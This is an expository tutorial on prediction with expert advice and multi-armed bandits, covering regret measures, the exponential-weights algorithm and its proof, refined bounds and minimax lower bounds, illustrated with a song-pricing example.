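# Prediction with expert advice and multi-armed bandits, from finite sets to continuous decision spaces

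## The two problems and how regret is measured

Prediction with expert advice and the multi-armed bandit are two mathematical models of repeated choice. In both, a learner picks one option from a fixed set in each round and incurs a loss. The learner wants its total loss to be close to that of the single best option in hindsight. In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees the loss of every option (an "expert") after each round, whereas in a bandit problem it sees only the loss of the option it chose (an "arm"). The bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and describes a gambler who must decide which of several machines to play next. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose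 a treatment for the next patient based on the results for earlier ones.

Pricing gives a simpler case. Each morning, a seller of a song download posts a price of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00 euro. One customer comes each day and buys exactly when the price is no higher than that customer's private limit. A sale earns the posted price and a refusal earns nothing. The loss is 1 minus the revenue. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a version of this as a running example.

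### The protocols

Let $K$ be the number of options and $T$ the number of rounds, or horizon. Each round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The environment sets a loss $\ell_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every option $a$.
2. The learner, who has not seen these losses, chooses an option $a_t$, possibly at random.
3. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$.
4. In the expert problem the learner now sees all $K$ losses (full feedback). In the bandit problem it sees $\ell_t(a_t)$ and nothing else (bandit feedback).

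The seller has full feedback if customers reveal their limits as they leave. A limit of 0.80 means that the four prices would have earned 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0, whichever one was posted. Under bandit feedback, the seller learns only what the posted price earned, and must sometimes post a price that looks poor to find out whether it is. This tension between exploration and exploitation does not arise under full feedback. Actual pricing gives the seller more than bandit feedback but less than full feedback. As Slivkins points out, a sale at 0.50 implies that 0.25 would also have sold, and a refusal at 0.75 implies a refusal at 1.00. A general bandit algorithm does not use these inferences.

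In the original form of the problem, experts issue forecasts, which the learner may blend. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that once the learner has to follow a single expert each round, only the experts' losses matter, not the content of their advice. An expert can then be a fixed choice, such as charging the same price every day.

Step 1 does not specify where the losses come from. In the stochastic setting, they are drawn independently each round from fixed distributions unknown to the learner. In the adversarial setting, they may be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. This covers customers whose tastes drift or follow a fashion, not just hostile opponents, and a guarantee proved in this setting holds without any model of the customers. Combining the two kinds of feedback with these two settings gives four problems.

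| | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Expert problem with independent draws | Stochastic bandit |
| Adversarial | Prediction with expert advice | Adversarial bandit |

The top left cell is the easy one, since a learner can simply play whichever option has the lowest average loss so far.

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round, while an adaptive adversary may set each round's losses in response to the learner's past choices. Slivkins gives a pricing example of an adaptive adversary, in which a discount on a new product attracts buyers who grow to like it and tell others, so later customers will pay more.

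### Three versions of regret

Write $\hat{L}_T = \ell_1(a_1) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T)$ for the learner's total loss, and $L_T(a) = \ell_1(a) + \dots + \ell_T(a)$ for the total loss of option $a$ had the learner chosen it every time. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight:

$$R_T = \hat{L}_T - \min_{a} L_T(a).$$

When outcomes are revenues instead of losses, the sign flips, so regret is the best fixed price's revenue minus the seller's. Suppose four customers, one per day, will pay at most 0.80, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.60. Posting 0.50 every day would have earned 2.00, more than any other price on the list. A seller who posted 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 earned 1.50 and has a regret of 0.50.

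Since the learner may randomise and the losses may be random too, $R_T$ is in general a random quantity, and there are two ways to average it. Expected regret is $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$, the average of the expression above. Pseudo-regret moves the minimum outside the expectation:

$$\bar{R}_T = \mathbb{E}[\hat{L}_T] - \min_{a} \mathbb{E}[L_T(a)].$$

The difference matters. If the price list has only two prices, 0.50 and 1.00, and each customer's limit is 0.50 or 1.00 with equal probability, the lower price always sells and earns 0.50. The higher price sells half the time and also earns 0.50 on average. Any pricing method therefore earns 0.50 a day in expectation, so its pseudo-regret is exactly zero.

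Over two days, the higher price earns 2 if both limits are high, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is, while the lower price always earns 1. The better price in hindsight therefore earns 2 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.25. The seller expects to earn 1, so expected regret is 0.25. Over 100 days it is about 2, and it keeps growing like the square root of $T$, even though no seller could have done better, because the benchmark price is chosen after the limits are known. Seldin works out the same effect for $K$ options whose losses are all fair coin flips, where pseudo-regret is zero and expected regret is roughly $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} T \ln K}$.

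Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, because the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. It is usually the more sensible measure for stochastic problems. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound it logarithmically in the horizon, whereas random fluctuations generally keep expected regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ or above. Slivkins notes, however, that logarithmic bounds do extend to expected regret when only one option has the best mean.

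Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal against an oblivious adversary with a fixed table of losses, because the best action's total loss is then not random. They can differ against an adaptive adversary, and *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that a bound on pseudo-regret does not necessarily carry over to expected regret.

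### Why the benchmark is one fixed option

Regret compares the seller with the best single price, even though the ideal price changes with every customer, because no learner can in general match the best price for each day. In the four-day example, the best daily prices would have earned 2.50, compared with 2.00 for the best single price. When customers' limits are 0.50 or 1.00 with equal probability, as in the earlier example, a seller who knew each limit in advance would earn 0.75 a day on average, while one who didn't would earn at most 0.50. Measured against the best daily prices, every learner therefore loses at least 0.25 a day on average. This regret grows in proportion to $T$ for all learners, so its growth rate doesn't distinguish good learners from bad ones.

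The same obstacle appears when we count competitors. There are $K$ fixed options but $K^T$ sequences of options. With full feedback, a learner can keep its regret against $N$ competitors to order $\sqrt{T \log N}$. For $N = K^T$ this bound is of order $T$, which is useless because regret cannot exceed $T$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. If the benchmark may switch options a fixed number of times, the logarithm of the number of sequences grows only like $\log(KT)$, and the bound is still useful.

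The fixed benchmark has a weakness too. Suppose the limits alternate between 0.50 on odd days and 1.00 on even days. Either fixed price averages 0.50 a day, so a seller with zero regret may earn only that much, while alternating between the two prices would earn 0.75. An expert can be any rule, not only a constant price, so the theory can handle this case by adding "alternate between the two prices" to the set of experts. This raises the question of how large the set can get before the guarantees fail.

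With an adaptive adversary, this benchmark may not show how a fixed choice would have performed. The formula evaluates the price 0.50 on the customers who came while the seller was posting other prices, but a seller who had posted 0.50 from the start might have met different customers. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) and, more recently, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) instead use "policy regret", which compares the learner's losses with those the fixed choice would have incurred if the adversary had been responding to it throughout.

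### Why the learner has to randomise

In the adversarial setting, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to have regret linear in the horizon $T$, even when the learner is compared only with fixed options. Suppose there are two experts. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can compute its next choice from the past, then assign loss 1 to that expert and loss 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$. The losses in each round add up to 1, so the two experts' total losses add up to $T$ and the better expert has lost at most $T/2$. The regret is therefore at least $T/2$. With $K$ experts, the same construction gives the best expert a total loss of at most $T/K$.

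An oblivious adversary is enough for this, because it can simulate the learner's rule beforehand and write down the whole table. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conclude that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only when the learner randomises.

The same problem arises in pricing, even though a single customer's limit determines the revenue of every price and the adversary cannot set the losses one by one. Suppose the prices are 0.50 and 1.00, and the adversary sends a customer with limit 0.50 whenever the seller is about to post 1.00, and one with limit 1.00 whenever the seller is about to post 0.50. If the seller posts 0.50 on $m$ of the $T$ days, revenue is $0.5m$. The fixed price 0.50 would have earned $0.5T$, and the fixed price 1.00 would have earned $m$. The better fixed price therefore earns at least $T/4$ more than the seller, whatever $m$ is.

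Randomising hides the learner's draw from the adversary, but not its probabilities. If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between two experts, a unit of loss on either one adds only half a unit to its expected loss, so the attack above yields an expected loss of $T/2$ instead of $T$. But if the adversary gives the first expert loss 1 and the second loss 0 in every round, the learner is again $T/2$ behind, in expectation, this time relative to the second expert. The learner therefore has to shift probability towards the expert with the smaller past loss, and do so gradually, because a learner that jumps straight to the current leader is deterministic again, except when there are ties.

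This all concerns a learner that must commit to one option when losses are arbitrary. In the stochastic setting, no adversary anticipates the learner's choices, so deterministic rules do well. They can also do well in the expert problem when the learner may average the forecasts and the loss is convex.

### Origins, and a question from 1952

The modern bandit problem starts with *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). A player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, and earns a dollar for every head. Robbins first tries a simple rule, which is to keep the coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run this costs at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking with it can cost 50 cents. A second rule reserves an increasingly sparse set of tosses for each coin,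 regardless of the results, and uses the coin with the higher average so far on all other tosses. Its income per toss converges to that of the better coin, so regret grows more slowly than the number of tosses. Robbins left open how small the worst-case loss can be for a given number of tosses.

James Hannan, who had begun research under Robbins, came to the full-feedback problem through game theory. In his 1957 paper, a player repeatedly plays a game with known payoffs and sees the opponent's moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, describe the strategy as a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past record. Its average regret per round tends to zero, a property now known as Hannan consistency. Few people noticed the result, perhaps because of the paper's cryptic notation, and computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s.

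Researchers discovered both problems more than once. Thomas Cover showed in 1965, for sequences of bits and two experts, that the smallest regret anyone can guarantee grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Around 1990 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and independently Volodya Vovk, made prediction with expert advice a model of machine learning. Baños studied the adversarial bandit in 1968 as a repeated game in which a player sees only their own payoffs. Peter Auer and colleagues rediscovered it decades later and connected it to multi-armed bandits.

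Nearly all of this work concerns a finite list of options, but Robbins had already posed a problem with a continuous range of options in his 1952 paper. An experimenter can treat a plant or animal at any intensity in some interval, and the mean response peaks at one unknown intensity. The goal is to choose intensities that maximize the expected total response. Robbins knew of no published sequential theory for this problem.

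In the continuous version of the seller's problem, the price can be any real number between 0 and 1 rather than one from a list. Regret is defined as before, because every run of customers still has a best fixed price in hindsight. That price equals one of the customers' limits, since raising a price that falls between two limits to the upper one loses no sales. But $K$ is now infinite, so the seller cannot try every price even once, and a price even slightly above a customer's limit earns nothing from that customer. Can a learner still guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$, and what information about neighbouring prices would that require?

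## Exponential weights over a finite set of experts

With finitely many experts, a learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ whatever the losses are, and the proof shows exactly where the number of experts matters. The simplest illustration of the idea behind the proof is yes-or-no forecasting in which one expert is never wrong.

### From halving to weighted majority

Suppose $N$ experts predict each morning whether it will rain. One of them is always right, but the learner does not know which. The halving algorithm starts with a list of all $N$ experts and follows the majority of those still on it. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the listed experts have erred too, and the algorithm removes them. After $m$ mistakes at most $N/2^m$ experts remain, including the perfect one, so $N/2^m \ge 1$ and therefore $m \le \log_2 N$. However many days pass, the learner makes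 at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 experts and at most 19 with a million.

Without a perfect expert, halving can strike off everybody. The weighted majority algorithm, due to Littlestone and Warmuth, is more forgiving. Every expert starts with weight 1, and each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The learner predicts whatever the heavier side predicts. When it errs, experts holding at least half of the total weight have erred, so the total falls to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of its previous value. If the best expert has made $m^*$ mistakes, its weight alone is $\beta^{m^*}$, and the total cannot be smaller than that:

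$$\beta^{m^*} \le N \left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^m .$$

Taking logarithms gives the bound that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) use to open *Prediction, Learning, and Games*:

$$m \le \frac{\log_2 N + m^* \log_2 (1/\beta)}{\log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}} .$$

For $\beta = 1/2$ this is about $2.41\,(m^* + \log_2 N)$. Moving $\beta$ closer to 1 lowers the multiplier of $m^*$ towards 2 but increases the $\log_2 N$ term. The multiplier never falls below 2, so if the best expert is wrong on a tenth of all days, the bound still allows the learner to be wrong on a fifth of them. No deterministic rule can improve on this factor of 2 in general, because the two-expert attack from the previous section works against every such rule.

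### The rule and the proof

Randomisation removes the factor of 2. The learner keeps the weights but follows a single expert drawn at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Losses can now be any numbers between 0 and 1, and a loss of $\ell$ multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, so that $e^{-\eta}$ plays the part of $\beta$. This rule is exponential weights, or Hedge. In round $t$ it chooses expert $i$ with probability

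$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the expert's total loss so far. The learning rate $\eta > 0$ controls how quickly probability moves towards the experts with small losses. With $\eta$ near zero the learner hardly reacts to the past, and with a very large $\eta$ it simply follows the current leader, which an adversary can exploit.

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best expert after $T$ rounds, and let $\bar\ell_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$.

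A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. The total weight at the end is therefore at least the weight of the best expert alone, $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$, and

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L^* - \ln N .$$

For the upper bound, consider a single round. Each weight shrinks by its own factor, so the ratio of the totals is an average of those factors under the learner's probabilities:

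$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} .$$

Hoeffding's lemma states that any random variable $X$ with values between $a$ and $b$ satisfies $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + s^2(b-a)^2/8$ for every real $s$. Here $X$ is the loss of the randomly drawn expert, $s = -\eta$ and $b - a = 1$, so

$$\ln \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8} .$$

Adding this up over all $T$ rounds, the left-hand sides telescope:

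$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta \sum_{t=1}^T \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8} .$$

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound. Putting them together and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar\ell_t - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The first term falls as $\eta$ grows and the second rises. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where the bound becomes

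$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar\ell_t - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} .$$

The lower bound depends on the number of experts through its $\ln N$ term. The best expert starts with a share $1/N$ of the total weight, and a smaller starting share weakens the bound. With infinitely many experts of weight 1, $W_0$ is infinite and the inequality gives no information. Unequal starting weights can fix this for a countable list, but a continuous distribution over an interval gives each individual price a share of zero.

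The proof requires bounded losses because it relies on Hoeffding's lemma. If losses range from 0 to $M$, the learner can divide them by $M$ before applying the rule, and the regret bound grows by the factor $M$. Seldin replaces the lemma with the elementary inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$. The resulting regret bound is $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$, twice the one from Hoeffding's lemma, but the intermediate bound requires only non-negative losses and depends on their average square instead of a fixed range. This is useful when the learner uses estimated losses that may be large.

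A learner that draws an expert at random according to the weights has expected loss $\bar\ell_t$. If the experts issue forecasts and the loss is convex in the forecast, the learner can instead announce the weighted average of the forecasts. Its loss is then at most $\bar\ell_t$, so the same bound holds without randomisation.

The probabilities $p_t$ depend only on past losses, and the inequalities hold for any sequence of losses, so the bound on expected regret also covers adaptive adversaries, which don't fix the losses in advance. It does not cover policy regret. The regret of an actual run can exceed the bound because the draws are random. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is about 152 over 10,000 rounds at 99 per cent confidence.

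### Three customers and three prices

We can run the rule by hand on the first three customers from the pricing example, whose limits are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.90. Let the experts be the fixed prices 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, with full feedback and losses defined as before. We set the learning rate to $\eta = 4 \ln 2 \approx 2.77$ so that every quarter of a euro in loss halves an expert's weight.

| Day | Limit | Probabilities of 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | Losses | Expected loss | Weights afterwards |
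|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50, 0.25, 1 | 0.583 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/16 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 4/13, 8/13, 1/13 | 0.50, 1, 1 | 0.846 | 1/16, 1/32, 1/256 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 16/25, 8/25, 1/25 | 0.50, 0.25, 1 | 0.440 | 1/64, 1/64, 1/4096 |

On the first day the price 0.75 does best, and its probability rises to 8/13. The second customer refuses that price, so its weight falls by a factor of 16 and 0.50 becomes the most probable price. After three days the two lower prices have each lost 1.50 in total and the seller's expected loss is about 1.87, so the regret is about 0.37. The general bound for this learning rate is $\ln 3/\eta + 3\eta/8 \approx 1.44$. The best learning rate for three rounds, about 1.71, would lower the bound to 1.28.

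About 0.25 of the gap between 0.37 and 1.44 arises because the proof keeps only one expert's weight at the end, dropping a second price with exactly the same weight. The remaining 0.81 comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which assumes the worst possible spread of losses in every round.

### How the bound grows

Over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the bound $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ is about 107 for 10 experts, 186 for 1,000 and 263 for a million. Going from ten experts to a million therefore multiplies the bound by only about 2.4. With a million experts, the learner's expected loss, averaged over the rounds, exceeds that of the best expert by at most about 0.026 per round. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this per-round bound. When $N$ and $T$ are both large, no forecaster can guarantee a smaller constant factor for general bounded losses.

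The mild dependence on $N$ comes from the exponential form of the weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also analyse a rule that weights each expert by the learner's past regret relative to it, counting negative regret as zero. Its regret bound is $\sqrt{TN}$, which grows with $T$ at the same rate as the exponential-weights bound, but for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds it is 3,162 instead of 186.

The rule as written updates every weight in every round, so its computing time grows in proportion to $N$, even though its regret barely grows with $N$.

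### When the horizon is unknown

The best learning rate depends on $T$, which a seller who does not know how long the shop will stay open cannot supply. The doubling trick divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. At the start of each period the learner discards its weights and begins again with the learning rate suited to that period's length. The regret over all periods is at most the sum of the separate bounds, and since these grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time, the sum is at most

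$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{\sqrt 2 - 1} \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \approx 3.41 \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} .$$

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds this raises the bound from 107 to 366.

A learner can avoid throwing away its experience by letting the learning rate fall over time. With $\eta_t = \sqrt{8 \ln N / t}$, which is the best fixed rate for a game ending at round $t$, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound of $2\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ plus a small term that does not depend on $T$. A sharper analysis appears in Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. For any decreasing sequence of learning rates,

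$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T} + \frac18 \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t ,$$

where $R_T$ counts the learner's expected losses. Choosing $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ makes each term at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T \ln N}$, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ at every $T$ simultaneously. The price of not knowing the horizon is now a factor of $\sqrt 2$, which means 152 instead of 107 in the example.

When Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022) wrote *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, it was still open for general $N$ whether a learner must incur even that factor. They studied a continuous-time version of the problem and found a rule that needs no horizon and matches the fixed-horizon constant as $N$ grows, provided the experts' gains are independent Brownian motions. Lower bounds usually come from such random, independent experts, so this suggests the factor might disappear for large $N$. A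 gap remains for two experts, where both optimal constants are known and the anytime one is about 1.6 times larger.

The methods also differ in ways that worst-case bounds do not show. Mourtada and Gaïffas consider independent draws in which one expert's mean loss is lower than every other's by at least a gap $\Delta$. With the decreasing rate $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, pseudo-regret is at most $(4 \ln N + 25)/\Delta$ for any number of rounds, because the learner starts to concentrate on the best expert after about $\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, roughly when that expert's lead becomes reliable. Exponential weights with a constant rate tuned to $T$ can still incur regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ in this easy setting. Its rate is so small that it needs about $\sqrt{T \ln N}/\Delta$ rounds to concentrate, and it loses up to $\Delta$ in each. The doubling trick does not adapt either, because each restart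 discards what it has learned about which expert is best.

The constants matter. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound that does not grow with $T$ is 342, so it is smaller than $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ only after about 51,000 rounds.

### When the best expert loses little

Halving makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes when some expert is perfect, whereas $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ keeps growing even then. Hoeffding's lemma is responsible, because it adds $\eta^2/8$ in every round, including rounds in which nobody loses anything. A different inequality for losses in $[0,1]$,

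$$\ln \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \le -(1 - e^{-\eta})\, \bar\ell_t ,$$

has no such term. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the learner's expected total loss is at most $(\eta L^* + \ln N)/(1 - e^{-\eta})$. If the learner knows $L^*$ in advance and sets $\eta = \ln(1 + \sqrt{2 \ln N / L^*})$, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{2 L^* \ln N} + \ln N .$$

As $L^*$ approaches zero, this bound approaches $\ln N$, which is logarithmic in the number of experts, like the guarantee for halving. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a best expert with a total loss of 100 gives a bound of 44 instead of 186. With a total loss of 5,000 the bound is 270, so the small-loss version is worse when even the best expert's loss averages one half per round. The learner doesn't know $L^*$ beforehand, but it can adjust its learning rate to the loss of the best expert so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report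 that this doubles the leading term. For binary outcomes and absolute loss, which is the probability that a randomised yes-or-no prediction is wrong, *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) had obtained a smaller leading term, $\sqrt{L^* \ln N}$, when $L^*$ is known.

Small-loss bounds still treat an expert that loses 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds like one that loses 1 in 1,000 rounds and nothing otherwise. Second-order bounds distinguish them by adding up squared losses. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, multiply each weight by $1 - \eta \ell$ instead of $e^{-\eta \ell}$. Since $\ln(1+z) \ge z - z^2$ for $z \ge -1/2$, the same argument about total weight bounds the regret relative to expert $i$ by

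$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta\, Q(i), \qquad Q(i) = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i)^2 ,$$

for any $\eta \le 1/2$. The steady expert that loses 0.1 each time has a total loss of 1,000 but a $Q$ of only 100. If it is the best of 1,000 experts, the well-tuned second-order bound is about 53, compared with 124 from the small-loss bound.

For exponential weights, they prove a bound of order $\sqrt{V \ln N} + \ln N$, where $V$ is the sum over rounds of the variance of the loss of an expert drawn from the learner's probabilities. If every expert loses 0.9 in every round, total losses and squared losses are both large, but $V$ is zero, as it should be when the choice of expert makes no difference. Adding the same amount to all losses in a round also leaves $V$ unchanged. However, $V$ depends on the learner's probabilities as well as the losses, so one must work out those probabilities to compute it. The sum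 over rounds of the squared difference between the largest and smallest loss in each round is a cruder substitute that depends only on the losses.

### Losses for which regret stops growing

The bounds so far use only the values of the losses. A learner that combines the experts' forecasts can do much better when the loss function has the right curvature. Suppose expert $i$ forecasts $f_t(i)$, the learner forecasts $z_t$, the outcome is $y_t$, and a loss function $\ell(z, y)$ scores each forecast. The loss is $\eta$-exp-concave if $e^{-\eta \ell(z,y)}$ is a concave function of $z$ for every outcome $y$.

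Let the learner announce the weighted average $z_t = \sum_i p_t(i) f_t(i)$, using exponential weights with this same $\eta$. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell(f_t(i), y_t)} \le e^{-\eta \ell(z_t, y_t)} .$$

The term $\eta^2/8$ has gone. Summing the logarithms gives $\ln(W_T/W_0) \le -\eta \hat L_T$, where $\hat L_T$ is the learner's total loss, and the old lower bound $-\eta L^* - \ln N$ still applies. Therefore

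$$\hat L_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} .$$

This bound does not grow with $T$. The proof uses no randomisation and does not require an upper limit on the losses. The learner does not need to know $T$ in advance, because the loss function determines $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ gives a better bound, so the learner should use the largest value for which the loss is exp-concave.

Logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is exp-concave with $\eta = 1$, so the regret is at most $\ln N$, or 6.9 for 1,000 experts. For the square loss $(z-y)^2$ with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, differentiating $e^{-\eta(z-y)^2}$ twice shows that it is concave in $z$ exactly when $(z-y)^2 \le 1/(2\eta)$ for all such $z$ and $y$. Since $(z-y)^2$ is at most 1, this holds for $\eta = 1/2$, and the regret is at most $2 \ln N$. The absolute loss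 $|z-y|$ is not exp-concave for any $\eta$ because it is linear on either side of the outcome.

Mixability, a notion due to Vovk, relaxes the requirement that the learner announce the weighted average. The proof needs only some forecast $z$ that satisfies

$$\ell(z, y) \le -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell(f_t(i), y)}$$

for every possible outcome $y$. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if such a forecast always exists, and the bound is again $\ln N/\eta$. Every exp-concave loss is mixable with the same $\eta$, but sometimes a larger $\eta$ is possible. The square loss is 2-mixable, which cuts its regret bound from $2 \ln N$ to $\tfrac12 \ln N$.

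A small case shows why the average is not good enough. One expert forecasts 0 and has probability 0.9, and another forecasts 1 and has probability 0.1. With $\eta = 2$, the condition allows a loss of at most 0.753 if the outcome is 1 and 0.045 if it is 0. The weighted average, 0.1, would lose 0.81 in the first case, which is too much. A forecast of 0.146 loses 0.729 or 0.021 and satisfies both limits. For binary outcomes a formula gives a suitable forecast directly:

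$$z_t = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\eta} \ln \frac{\sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell(f_t(i), 1)}}{\sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell(f_t(i), 0)}} ,$$

with values outside $[0,1]$ moved to the nearer endpoint. No formula based on the weighted average alone can achieve the same for the square loss, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note.

The seller cannot get this improvement by averaging prices. If the customer's limit is 0.50, a price of 0.50 earns 0.50 and a price of 1.00 earns nothing, but their average, 0.75, also earns nothing. The loss at the average price is higher than the average loss, so the form of Jensen's inequality that the proof needs fails for every $\eta$. Choosing a price at random avoids this problem, but the expected loss is then linear in the probabilities and the $\sqrt T$ bound applies.

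Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, study forecasts of binary outcomes under smooth losses. They find that, for a large class of these losses, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee against $N$ arbitrary experts either is of order $\ln N$, as with the square and logarithmic losses, or grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, as with the absolute loss.

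## The smallest regret any forecaster can guarantee

When losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, no learner can guarantee a better regret rate than the $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ of exponential weights. The proof uses an adversary that sets the losses by tossing coins, regardless of what the learner does.

### Coin flips against any learner

Let every loss $\ell_t(i)$ be 0 or 1 according to its own fair coin. The learner chooses before the coins land, so it expects to lose 1/2 in each round and $T/2$ in total, however it plays. Expert $i$ loses $T/2 - Z_i/2$, where $Z_i$ is a random walk that goes up by 1 in each round the expert escapes a loss and down by 1 otherwise. The expected regret is therefore the same for every learner:

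$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} Z_i\Big].$$

A single walk typically ends within about $\sqrt T$ of zero, but the highest of $N$ independent walks ends much higher. The chance that one walk ends above $x\sqrt T$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, so about $N e^{-x^2/2}$ of them do. This number falls to 1 near $x = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the highest walk ends at about $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ and the regret is about $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$.

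*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) makes this precise by setting the threshold slightly lower, at $x = \sqrt{2\ln N - 2\ln\ln N}$, so that the expected number of walks above it grows with $N$. For normal variables, the probability that no walk exceeds the threshold is at most $e^{-\sqrt{\ln N}/6.35}$, which tends to zero. In these cases the highest walk is still at least as high as any particular one, so they lower its average height only a little. As $T$ and then $N$ go to infinity, the regret divided by $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ tends to 1, which matches the upper bound for exponential weights, including the constant.

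Although pseudo-regret is zero under these coin flips, the lower bound also holds for a fixed table of losses. If a learner's regret averaged over all tables is at least some number, then its regret on at least one table is at least that number. An oblivious adversary can use that table, on which the best expert's loss is lower than the learner's expected loss.

Knowing the experts' forecasts in advance does not help much either. Haussler and colleagues show that, for some sets of experts, even a learner who knows every round's forecasts beforehand will have regret close to the general upper bound on some sequence of outcomes.

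The convergence in $N$ is slow. Over 10,000 rounds, the normal approximation implies that the coin-flipping adversary forces a regret of about 77 with 10 experts (upper bound 107), 162 with 1,000 (upper bound 186) and 243 with a million (upper bound 263). Orabona and Pal's explicit lower bound covers finite $N$ and $T$, but it is so loose that it is negative for 1,000 experts.

The argument also relies on experts whose losses vary independently, whereas the losses of fixed prices all depend on the same customer. A particular family of experts may therefore allow less regret than $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which matters once the family is infinite.

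### Exact play with few experts

With two experts, an adversary that tosses an independent coin for each expert forces a regret of only about $0.282\sqrt T$, because in about half of the rounds both experts lose the same amount and the difference between their total losses doesn't change. Cover's 1965 adversary tosses one coin per round to decide which expert does well. The difference is then a random walk that moves every round, and the regret rises to $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)} \approx 0.399\sqrt T$. Cover showed that no adversary can force more against the best learner. The bound for exponential weights is $0.589\sqrt T$, nearly 50% larger.

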